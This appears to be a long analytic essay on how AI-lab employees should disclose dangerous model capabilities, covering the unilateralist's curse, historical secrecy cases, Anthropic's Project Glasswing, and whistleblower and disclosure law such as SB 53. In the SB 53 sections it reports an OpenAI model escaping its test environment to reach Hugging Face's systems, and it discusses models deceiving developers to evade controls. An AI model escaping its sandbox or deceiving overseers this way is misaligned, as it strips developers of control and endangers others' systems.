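Even insiders who care only about the public can reveal too much if each acts on her own judgement. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, someone will take it more often than is best. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

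Suppose ten insiders know the prompts, and publishing them would do one unit of harm. Each insider estimates the effect of publishing. Their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit, so most estimates are within one unit of the truth. An insider publishes if she thinks it would do more good than harm, which happens only if her error is more than one unit in the favourable direction. For a lone insider, the chance of this is about 16%. The chance that at least one of the ten publishes is

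1 − 0.841^10 ≈ 82%

The chance is so high because the insider who rates disclosure most favourably decides for everybody. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. The 100 employees who each had a 2% chance of wrongly publishing a dangerous method had the same problem.

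If publishing would instead do one unit of good, each insider would publish with a probability of 84%, and at least one of the ten would almost certainly do so. This assumes that they act on their own judgement and, unlike players in the volunteer's dilemma, don't wait for each other. A large group of such people is therefore very good at getting useful information out, but it is also very likely to release information that does harm.

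The same arithmetic applies when anyone can block disclosure. Suppose a report to health officials would do one unit of good but needs approval from ten managers, whose judgements err as in the earlier example. The chance that at least one wrongly refuses is again about 82%. A company that lets every department veto a warning reduces the risk of harmful disclosure but raises the risk of blocking useful warnings.

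### Deferring to the group

As a remedy, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. To follow it, they could talk to each other, discount their own estimates, or defer to the group's decision.

Talking is the best of these options if there is time, because it lets people correct each other's mistakes. If the ten insiders shared their estimates and acted on the average, they would wrongly publish less than 0.1% of the time. But they would have to find each other first, and they might not finish talking in the weeks before a release.

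An insider who can't talk to the others can still allow for them by setting a higher bar for publishing. If each of the ten publishes only when she expects it to do at least 1.1 units of good, the group's chance of wrongly publishing falls to a lone insider's 16%. If publishing would really do one unit of good, at least one of the ten would still almost certainly publish. But if the other nine don't actually have the information, the one who does would stay silent about 55% of the time, even though publishing would do good. In a company that keeps its teams apart, she may have no idea how many others know.

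A vote also works well if the insiders' errors are independent. In that case, if they publish only when at least six of the ten agree, they wrongly publish about 0.2% of the time. But colleagues often make the same mistake for the same reason. For example, nine of them may trust the safeguards because they all read the same reassuring memo. They would then outvote the tenth, who rightly distrusts the safeguards after running a test in which they failed.

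*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone and cites the original paper's concession that the historical record does not clearly support the principle of conformity. This is a serious problem for the principle, although the record may be biased, because people remember the dissenters who turned out to be right and probably forget many whose colleagues had good reason to stop them.

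An evaluator has most reason to defer to her colleagues when a mistake would be severe and impossible to undo, as with publishing prompts. She has much less reason to defer about a confidential report, because a false alarm there would do little harm. She should show her evidence to colleagues before telling anyone outside the organisation. If they still disagree with her, she should accept their judgement about publishing the method, but she doesn't need their agreement to tell an official that the capability exists.

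### Physicists and uranium

In January 1939 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, published the evidence that led physicists to recognise nuclear fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that if each split uranium atom released more neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest keeping such results out of the journals. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, both at Columbia University, found the extra neutrons in March and held back their papers.

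Joliot-Curie's group refused to join them. His argument was that the news was getting out anyway. In March the group published its own finding that fission releases neutrons, and in April it published an estimate of their number. The Americans then published too. Within days of the April paper, two scientists in Hamburg told the German army that uranium might make an explosive far more powerful than any other. One team's decision ended the silence for everyone, much as in the unilateralist's curse.

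The second attempt went better. In June 1940 an American journal still printed the discovery of neptunium, the first element beyond uranium, and British scientists protested. That year the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to check papers on fission, and American authors agreed to delay publication at its request. Fermi withheld a result showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, got a discouraging result, and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, because Germany also put far less money into its project than the United States did.

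The secrecy also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American and British journals, guessed the reason, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. This is the risk that Bostrom describes.

Szilard tried to keep the measurements out of the journals, but he made sure that a government knew what they meant. In the summer of 1939, he helped to write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. That warning wasn't harmless either, since it helped to start the American project that built the bomb.

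### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December a board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Scientists and health officials with a good reason would get the full papers. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year.

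The compromise failed, partly because no system existed for sharing the details with only some people. In February a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full. The American board considered revised versions in March and changed its mind, voting for publication unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

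Nobody is known to have used the papers in an attack. This is only weak evidence that publication was safe, because biological attacks are very rare. The papers may also have helped health officials to recognise dangerous strains. Because nobody had set up a confidential channel in advance, the journals could only tell everyone or no one, although the board's first choice was to tell some people.

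### Private reports with a deadline

Software security has had a channel for private disclosure for decades. A researcher who finds a flaw first tells the people who maintain the software, and publishes later. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), the usual convention is to publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix if one arrives sooner. The delay gives users time to install the fix before attackers learn about the flaw.

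The deadline gives maintainers a reason not to ignore the report. Project Zero, a Google security team that sets 90-day deadlines, found that companies took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, compared with about 80 in 2018. Other things changed in those years, so the deadline may explain only part of the improvement.

A dangerous capability is harder to fix than a flaw in a browser. The company can withhold the model or strengthen its safeguards, but neither protects against another company's model with the same capability. Protecting everyone from a pathogen might require a new vaccine or better screening of DNA orders, which could take years. Publishing the evaluator's prompts after 90 days would therefore make no sense. A deadline for telling the public that the capability exists is much more reasonable, and would stop the company from using a confidential report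 to hide the result.

### A coordinator for dangerous capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal by Joe O'Brien and colleagues based on interviews with 66 experts, adapts this practice to AI. A "finder", such as a company's own testers or an outside evaluator, reports a dangerous capability to a coordinator, ideally within the US government. Before the public is told, the coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to "defenders" who can act on them. For a biological capability, the defenders might include the health department and the companies that make DNA to order.

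The scheme works only if attackers don't yet know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want to tell only the people who need to know, and to give defenders as much time as possible. In that time, they write, governments could test similar models for the same capability or require better security against theft, and cybersecurity firms could use a model that is good at hacking to find and repair flaws.

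The proposal treats the coordinator as a minimum and does not rule out other routes for whistleblowers. It also notes that if the rules are vague, companies afraid of punishment might overwhelm the coordinator with trivial reports, while companies unsure of their legal protection might report too little. Many of the experts thought existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague.

In one hypothetical case, a company discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, who informs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main US agency for defending civilian networks. Less than two years after this hypothetical was published, Anthropic faced a similar situation with Claude Mythos, but there was no coordinator and the company chose the recipients itself.

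### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company's model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Many of the partners had already been using it for several weeks.

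Anthropic varied the detail by audience. It told the public that the capability existed and roughly how strong it was, and it published technical accounts of some flaws that maintainers had already fixed. For many other flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash of the details, which lets it prove later that it knew them without revealing them now. It gave the details themselves to the maintainers of the affected software. In August, The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reported a further variation, in which customers receive what the later Mythos 5 finds in their code but can't use the model directly.

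The programmer Simon Willison thought the restriction was necessary (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). But Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that a handful of unauthorised people had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. A plan that depends on keeping attackers away from a model should allow for such failures, particularly as more people get access.

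Governments got access to Mythos in an odd order. Anthropic said in April that it had been discussing the model with American officials. Two weeks later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA had no access, though other agencies were using it. Defense One (2026) reported that CISA had access by June, and its sources said the White House had not set clear parameters for using the model. The EU's cybersecurity agency was about to get access at around the same time (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)). By then, Apple and Microsoft had been using the model for about two months. A coordinator of the kind O'Brien and colleagues proposed would presumably have told CISA first.

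The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* cites an unnamed official as saying that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 organisations to 120. One reason was the risk of misuse. The other, that Anthropic might not have enough computing power, is unrelated to information hazards.

### Who was left out

In *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, Scorah and Petras (2026) call the warning "laudable, and warranted" but object that Anthropic included no labour union, civil society group or organisation that holds AI companies to account. It mostly warned large companies, some of which profit from AI development. Scorah and Petras have an interest here because they helped to found a group that works on AI accountability, but their criticism doesn't depend on it.

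Unions and watchdogs don't need to see any unrepaired flaws to discuss whose systems to protect first, or what to tell hospital staff who would have to work through an attack. Anthropic could reply that a union can't repair a browser. That is a good reason to withhold the details of the flaws, since sharing them would create a data hazard and help nobody, but it doesn't justify excluding unions and watchdogs from those decisions.

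Watchdogs could also check whether the danger is real. The security expert Bruce Schneier complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic withholds the details and asks for trust, and he denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic cites outside tests in response. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. But the public can't see most of the evidence, and a company could exaggerate a hazard to advertise its product as easily as it could hide one. An independent body with access to the evidence could help with both problems.

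### Seven months of results

Early results showed that limited disclosure can do a lot of good when the recipients can act on it. In the May update, Anthropic reported that its partners had together found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two Firefox versions before.

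Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, and they had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

That problem got worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public records of open-source flaws as of 2 November. Anthropic listed 37,966 findings but had marked only 217 as fixed, 15 more than in September. Comparing fixes with the total makes the record look worse than it is, because most of the findings had not reached anyone who could fix them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives figures for a fairer comparison. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports, Anthropic had told maintainers about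 5,083 flaws, and about 4% of those were marked as fixed.

Even this figure is probably too low. VulnCheck counted 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, twice as many as Anthropic had marked as fixed, and the records omit fixes that partners such as Mozilla made in their own products. VulnCheck also sells security services, so it isn't neutral. Still, 15 recorded fixes in eight weeks is very few.

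Many reports are wrong or unimportant, which is part of the difficulty. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34, he rejected 19 as not being security flaws and rated six as low severity. Anthropic's staff couldn't check reports fast enough, so the company had started sending unchecked ones to maintainers who asked for everything.

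VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and took this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. The low number could also mean that private disclosure worked, because attackers didn't learn about the other flaws in time.

Besides choosing a safe recipient, the evaluator should ask whether that person has time to act on her report. A discreet official with no staff to read it is as poorly placed to act as a volunteer with 45 reports and a day job. The evaluator should send one result she has checked instead of everything she has.

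### Does a hazard ever justify telling nobody?

Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone will use the evaluator's model in an attack next year. If she tells health officials, there is a 1% chance that her report will leak, and a leak would raise the chance of an attack to 10%. Taking both possibilities together, the report raises the chance of an attack from 2% to

0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 10% = 2.08%

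The report is therefore slightly dangerous. But if officials can use it to halve the harm an attack would do, telling them reduces the expected harm by almost half. The report is worthwhile as long as they can reduce the harm of an attack by more than about 4%. If they can do nothing, it is slightly better not to tell them.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the test for staying silent. For each possible recipient, the risk of a leak or misuse must outweigh any help the recipient could give. This is plausible when the recipient is a newspaper and the disclosure is a page of prompts. It may be plausible for a government that would rather use the capability than defend against it, since governments do build weapons after warnings, as happened after the Einstein letter. But it is very hard to show for every possible recipient. The company's own security team, for example, already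 has access to the model and can usually restrict it, so telling that team creates little new risk.

The case for telling nobody is strongest when a dangerous idea exists only in one person's head, nobody else is likely to have it, and nobody could defend against it. Someone with such an idea might do well to forget it. The evaluator's situation is different because the capability is in the model whether or not she mentions it. A colleague, a thief or a customer could find it next month with a different test.

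An information hazard can limit whom an employee tells and how much she tells them, and it can justify a short delay. If she discovers that one prompt defeats the safeguards of a model already on sale, she should tell the security team at once and nobody outside until the team has had a chance to block it. If the prompt still works a month later, the hazard becomes a reason to tell a regulator, because attackers have also had that month to find the prompt.

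## What does the law require of companies and protect for staff?

Suppose the evaluator tells a regulator that her company's new model can help a novice grow a pathogen. One kind of law might require somebody to report this, and another might forbid the company to punish her for doing so. The two don't always apply together. An employee may be free to report something her company has no duty to report, and an outside contractor who reports a company for breaking a reporting rule may have no protection.

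The most detailed American law on both questions is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Outsiders can't always tell which companies these are, because companies often keep their computing figures private. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could name only OpenAI as a large frontier developer in January 2026, though the list has probably grown since.

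### What California companies must report

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities and how it responds to the results. By the time it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response.

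SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

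The 15-day and 24-hour deadlines apply to four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The second is death or injury caused by somebody stealing or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The third is death or injury caused by a developer losing control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Only the fourth kind can happen before there is any harm, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

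The evaluator's result is therefore not an incident. The table shows what a large developer must do at each stage.

| Situation | What SB 53 requires | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find the capability in an unreleased model | No report of the result itself | None |
| The company assesses the catastrophic risk from using the model internally | A confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company chooses |
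| The company releases the model | A public summary of its risk assessments and their results | By the day of release |
| Someone uses the model in an attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people | An incident report to the Office | 15 days after discovery |
| Such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A report to an appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |

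The pathogen result might not appear in the quarterly summary, which covers risks from the company's own use of the model, because the main danger comes from outside users. So the law may not require the company to tell anyone about the result until it releases the model.

The company's own framework may fill this gap. If the company promises in its framework to strengthen safeguards or inform the government once a model reaches a certain score, breaking that promise violates SB 53 and can lead to a penalty of up to $1 million. But the company writes the framework, so it can limit these obligations by promising little.

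The company also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Before release, it can stay silent about the pathogen result, but it can't announce that the model is no help with pathogens. Diogenes similarly argued that the grain merchant in Cicero's example could stay silent but not deceive.

SB 53 excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This resembles the additive view, except that it considers what the model adds rather than what the employee's report adds. A company could argue that its model only repeats information from a library book, but not that it only repeats information available from a rival's foundation model, because the comparison excludes other such models.

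The public may learn little from these disclosures. Companies can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, although they must describe what they removed and why. CalMatters (2025) noted that nobody can obtain the incident reports through a public records request, and that the versions legislators see may also be redacted. The Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing anonymised annual reports on incidents on 1 January 2027.

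### Which California staff may report

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for making certain reports, or from using a contract to prevent those reports. A covered employee is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The evaluator almost certainly qualifies, because her job is to find out whether the model could help with a biological weapon.

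It is less clear which other employees the definition covers, and a court may have to decide. LawAI points out that it might cover a large share of a company's staff or only part of its safety team. One argument for the broad reading is that the whistleblower chapter defines incidents slightly differently from the rest of the law, and includes theft of model weights that leads only to a loss of property. Anyone who protects the company's computers is arguably responsible for that risk.

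A covered employee may report if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. She may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists or outside researchers. It also doesn't include the Office of Emergency Services for a danger that breaks no law, although that office receives the company's own summaries. The Attorney General may pass her report on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

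In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) finds it unclear whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority" under the law. An employee who reports to one could therefore lose her job. Luskin also finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the US Attorney General, but this probably makes no practical difference, since the US Attorney General is a federal authority anyway.

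Other employees depend on an older California law, which protects anyone who reports a suspected violation of any law to a government agency or to someone in the company who can deal with it. While the company stays silent, that law does not protect the salesperson who has only heard about the pathogen result. If the company publishes a misleading statement about the model, he may report the statement to the authorities.

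Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The company must send the reporting employee monthly updates on its investigation, and must show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors every quarter, except for any officer or director accused in a report. LawAI welcomes this but notes two weaknesses. An employee can use the channel if she acts in good faith, but if her identity comes out, she is protected from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for her belief. The law also doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to identify her, which may be easy if only four people saw the result.

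If a company dismisses an employee who made a report, she must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps her a good deal, because the company holds most of the evidence about its motives. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and to pay her legal fees if she wins.

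The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. A company at the $500 million threshold takes in that much about every ten minutes. A lawsuit is a more serious deterrent, although Luskin and LawAI disagree about how serious. LawAI says a successful employee is entitled to damages. Luskin complains that the new law doesn't specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and expects companies to litigate the question.

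### The objections to SB 53

The most important criticism, made by Ganz and Koch in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, is that for released models the law leaves the reporting of concrete risks entirely to whistleblowers. The company must summarise its assessment at release, but it has no duty to update that assessment if it discovers a new danger. An employee who knows about the danger must then decide whether to risk her career by reporting it.

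If the evaluator finds the pathogen capability a month after release, no deadline starts until harm occurs, unless the framework contains a relevant promise. Ganz and Koch hope the Office of Emergency Services will use its powers to demand detailed assessments. That may be optimistic, because the law requires the Office to set up a way to submit the internal-use summaries but doesn't clearly let it dictate their contents.

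SB 53 also does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, although companies often hire them to test models. Ganz and Koch report that legislators cut protections for outside evaluators at the last minute. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility. If a company ignores an outside tester's warning, a confidentiality agreement can prevent him from taking it to the board or a regulator. A contractor who works full time for one company might persuade a court that he is an employee, but he would have to speak up before knowing whether he was protected.

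The threshold is also hard to judge. SB 53 requires a risk of death or serious injury to more than fifty people. The evaluator in the earlier example thought that fifty lives were at stake, which falls short unless she also expected at least one serious injury. The law doesn't specify how likely the harm must be to count as "foreseeable and material", so she can't tell whether a 5% chance is enough. She doesn't have to be right, as LawAI emphasises, but she does need a reasonable belief about a number that nobody can measure.

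This objection is weaker for a contagious pathogen than for a toxin or a cyberattack, because a pathogen could easily infect more than 50 people. The single-incident requirement excludes a model that contributes to hundreds of deaths one at a time. LawAI also points out that a cyberattack directed by a human doesn't count, however large. An employee worried about a model like Claude Mythos would therefore have to explain what it might do on its own, even if she mainly feared what criminals would do with it.

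The Hugging Face breach shows how much the definitions leave out. An OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it would have been unclear whether the law protected an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told a government body. Under SB 53, she would have needed to foresee more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The breach seems to have caused far less harm than that, so it may not have been a reportable incident either, unless the model's behaviour counted as deceiving OpenAI to escape its controls.

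An employee's report might also fail to delay the release. According to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make the company change course.

### Why protect so few people?

Legislators had some good reasons for a narrow law. The people responsible for assessing catastrophic risks are usually the best judges of them, so their reports should be better informed. A small state office can investigate a few good reports more easily than hundreds of rumours. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, companies could obtain their rivals' secrets by hiring their staff, and an attacker might learn how to reproduce a dangerous capability.

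A high threshold also makes sense for a company's duties, because a company facing a $1 million penalty should be able to tell in advance what it has to report, and a state may reasonably want to start with the worst dangers. The earlier draft of SB 53 that LawAI describes set an even higher threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, but it also protected contractors.

These reasons are less convincing as grounds for limiting who may report without being punished. SB 53 protects reports only to officials and people inside the company, so protecting more staff wouldn't make trade secrets or dangerous methods public. Nor would officials have to review every report. Under the law, the Office of Emergency Services "shall" review developers' incident reports but only "may" review those from the public, and the Attorney General could be given the same choice about reports from staff.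 A better law would keep the high threshold for companies and drop it for staff who report in confidence.

### Protection in New York, Illinois and the European Union

Several other laws protect more people or a wider range of concerns.

| Law | Whom it protects | What the report must concern |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covered employees in California | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 |
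| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | A violation of any law |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Current and former employees and individual contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| Illinois's general whistleblower law | All employees | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety |
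| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors and contractors' staff | A breach of the EU laws it covers, including the AI Act |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors | A security weakness, a violation of federal law on AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |

An evaluator in New York could report the pathogen result without estimating how many people it might kill, because a serious danger to one person is enough there, according to LawAI. She must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, except in some cases, such as imminent and serious danger. Illinois, like New York, has a general law she could rely on, whatever duties the state's separate AI measure, SB 315, places on companies.

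New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act mainly sets duties for companies. From 1 January 2027, it will require large developers to publish their safety measures and report safety incidents. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she said companies would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred, compared with 15 days in California. She also said the law built on California's framework, so a worrying test result alone probably won't count as an incident in New York either.

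Without waiting for the RAISE Act, the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, has asked workers who know about unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through a secure website. According to Mondaq, her office could act on them under its general powers and existing laws on data security and computer hacking. The evaluator can send her result through the website, but her protection still comes from the whistleblower law.

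The European Union requires more of companies before any harm occurs. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks to the public, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident by actual harm, as California mostly does. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed a voluntary code of practice, under which they give the AI Office a detailed report on a new model around the time of its release. That report should include the evaluator's result. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

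The AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. Since August 2026 the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it also protects contractors' staff and a whistleblower's relatives who might suffer retaliation in their own jobs. A dangerous capability isn't itself a breach, so an employee in Paris would have to report something like a failure to assess or reduce the risk. Ganz and Koch suggest that American staff might use the European channel if no expert American office exists. They could report anonymously, but SB 53 doesn't list the AI Office as a recipient, so an evaluator in San Francisco would take a considerable legal risk.

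### The federal whistleblower bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would give staff the same protection in every state and stop employers from forcing them into private arbitration. It would not require companies to report anything.

Sayidali and colleagues call it the strongest of the current proposals because it covers substantial and specific dangers even when no law is broken. They add that this standard has applied to federal employees for decades, and that courts haven't required a catastrophe to meet it. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the test slightly differently, as covering a company's failure to respond appropriately to a danger. On that wording, an employee who reported the result before her managers had decided what to do might have weaker protection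 than one who waited until they had made a bad decision, and it would be better to protect both.

The bill had not passed by December 2026. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Legal 500 still listed it as pending on 5 November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Senate voted in July not to begin debating the defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, and on 1 December members of Congress were still arguing about what to put in it. If neither measure passes before the current Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to introduce them again in the next one.

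### Could Congress override the state laws?

Federal law can pre-empt (replace or block) state law. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

The first federal attempts to block state AI laws did not produce a statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on such laws. That December, President Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge them in court, but the head of a privacy group said that a president has no authority to eliminate them (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). The White House has also pressured state legislators. In February 2026 it called a Utah bill "unfixable". The bill, which would have required companies to report safety incidents within 15 days and given whistleblowers a right to sue, died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast's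 *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Its sponsor plans to try again (Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026)).

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would have pre-empted state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes. They followed it in July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers regarding transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting.

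Those areas include most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act require of companies. Whistleblower protection isn't one of them, and the bill exempts laws that apply generally, so California's older whistleblower law would probably survive. But that law protects most employees only when they report a violation. If Congress removed a company's duty to report incidents, staff would also lose protection for reporting breaches of that duty, unless federal law imposed a similar duty.

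The technology industry has a reasonable argument for a single rule. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association, says inconsistent state rules cost small companies most and could lead some to withdraw from certain states. This argument is weaker against reporting laws that apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. A single rule as strong as the strongest state law might also help an evaluator who doesn't know which state's law covers her.

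On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte hadn't agreed to her changes, and that Democrats had won majorities in both chambers for the Congress that begins in January. Complete pre-emption of state laws therefore looks less likely than it did in June, but nobody has yet published the full text of the new version.

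### What a company must tell investors

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement with the SEC that includes a prospectus for investors. The prospectus must describe the material factors that make the investment risky and any known uncertainties likely to affect the company's finances. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

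In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that whether a possible future event is material depends on its probability and magnitude. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone will use the evaluator's model in an attack that would cost the company $20 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. The expected loss is $1 billion, which most investors would want to know about. If the attack would cost only $20 million, the expected loss is $1 million, and a large company could probably leave the risk out of its disclosures. The calculation counts the company's losses but not the victims', so a deadly capability may matter little to investors if nobody could hold the company responsible.

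A vague risk warning may not protect a company from investor lawsuits if it already knows of a specific problem. In 2018 Google discovered that a software flaw had exposed private data from its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, did not disclose the flaw and told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risks hadn't materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that investors could sue over those statements, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. An AI company would face a similar problem if it warned in its prospectus that its models might one day help someone make a weapon when its own tests had shown that a model already could.

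Companies that sell shares privately, as AI companies often do, don't have to publish a prospectus. They still must not mislead buyers, but the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that the general rule against securities fraud covers half-truths and not pure silence. A private company can therefore often say nothing about the pathogen result, as long as what it does say isn't misleading without it. Companies with publicly traded shares must report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material, but no equivalent rule covers dangerous capabilities.

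These duties fall on the company. For a prospectus, they also fall on the company's directors and the executives who sign it. An evaluator has no duty to correct a prospectus, but the Dodd-Frank Act protects her if she tells the SEC about a suspected breach of securities law, even at a private company. At a public company, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects her if she reports suspected fraud to a supervisor or a member of Congress. Neither law requires her to estimate deaths or damage. If the prospectus contradicts her test result, she may therefore have better protection for telling the SEC that investors were misled than for telling a health official that people could die.

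## What happens when staff disclose, and which channels work?

### Managers

The evaluator will normally tell her manager first. He may be able to stop a test the same afternoon. He also already has access to the confidential details, so telling him reveals nothing to outsiders. Telling him usually does her little harm, unless he comes to see her as a nuisance.

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed the company's top executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the New York Times report that made the emails public.

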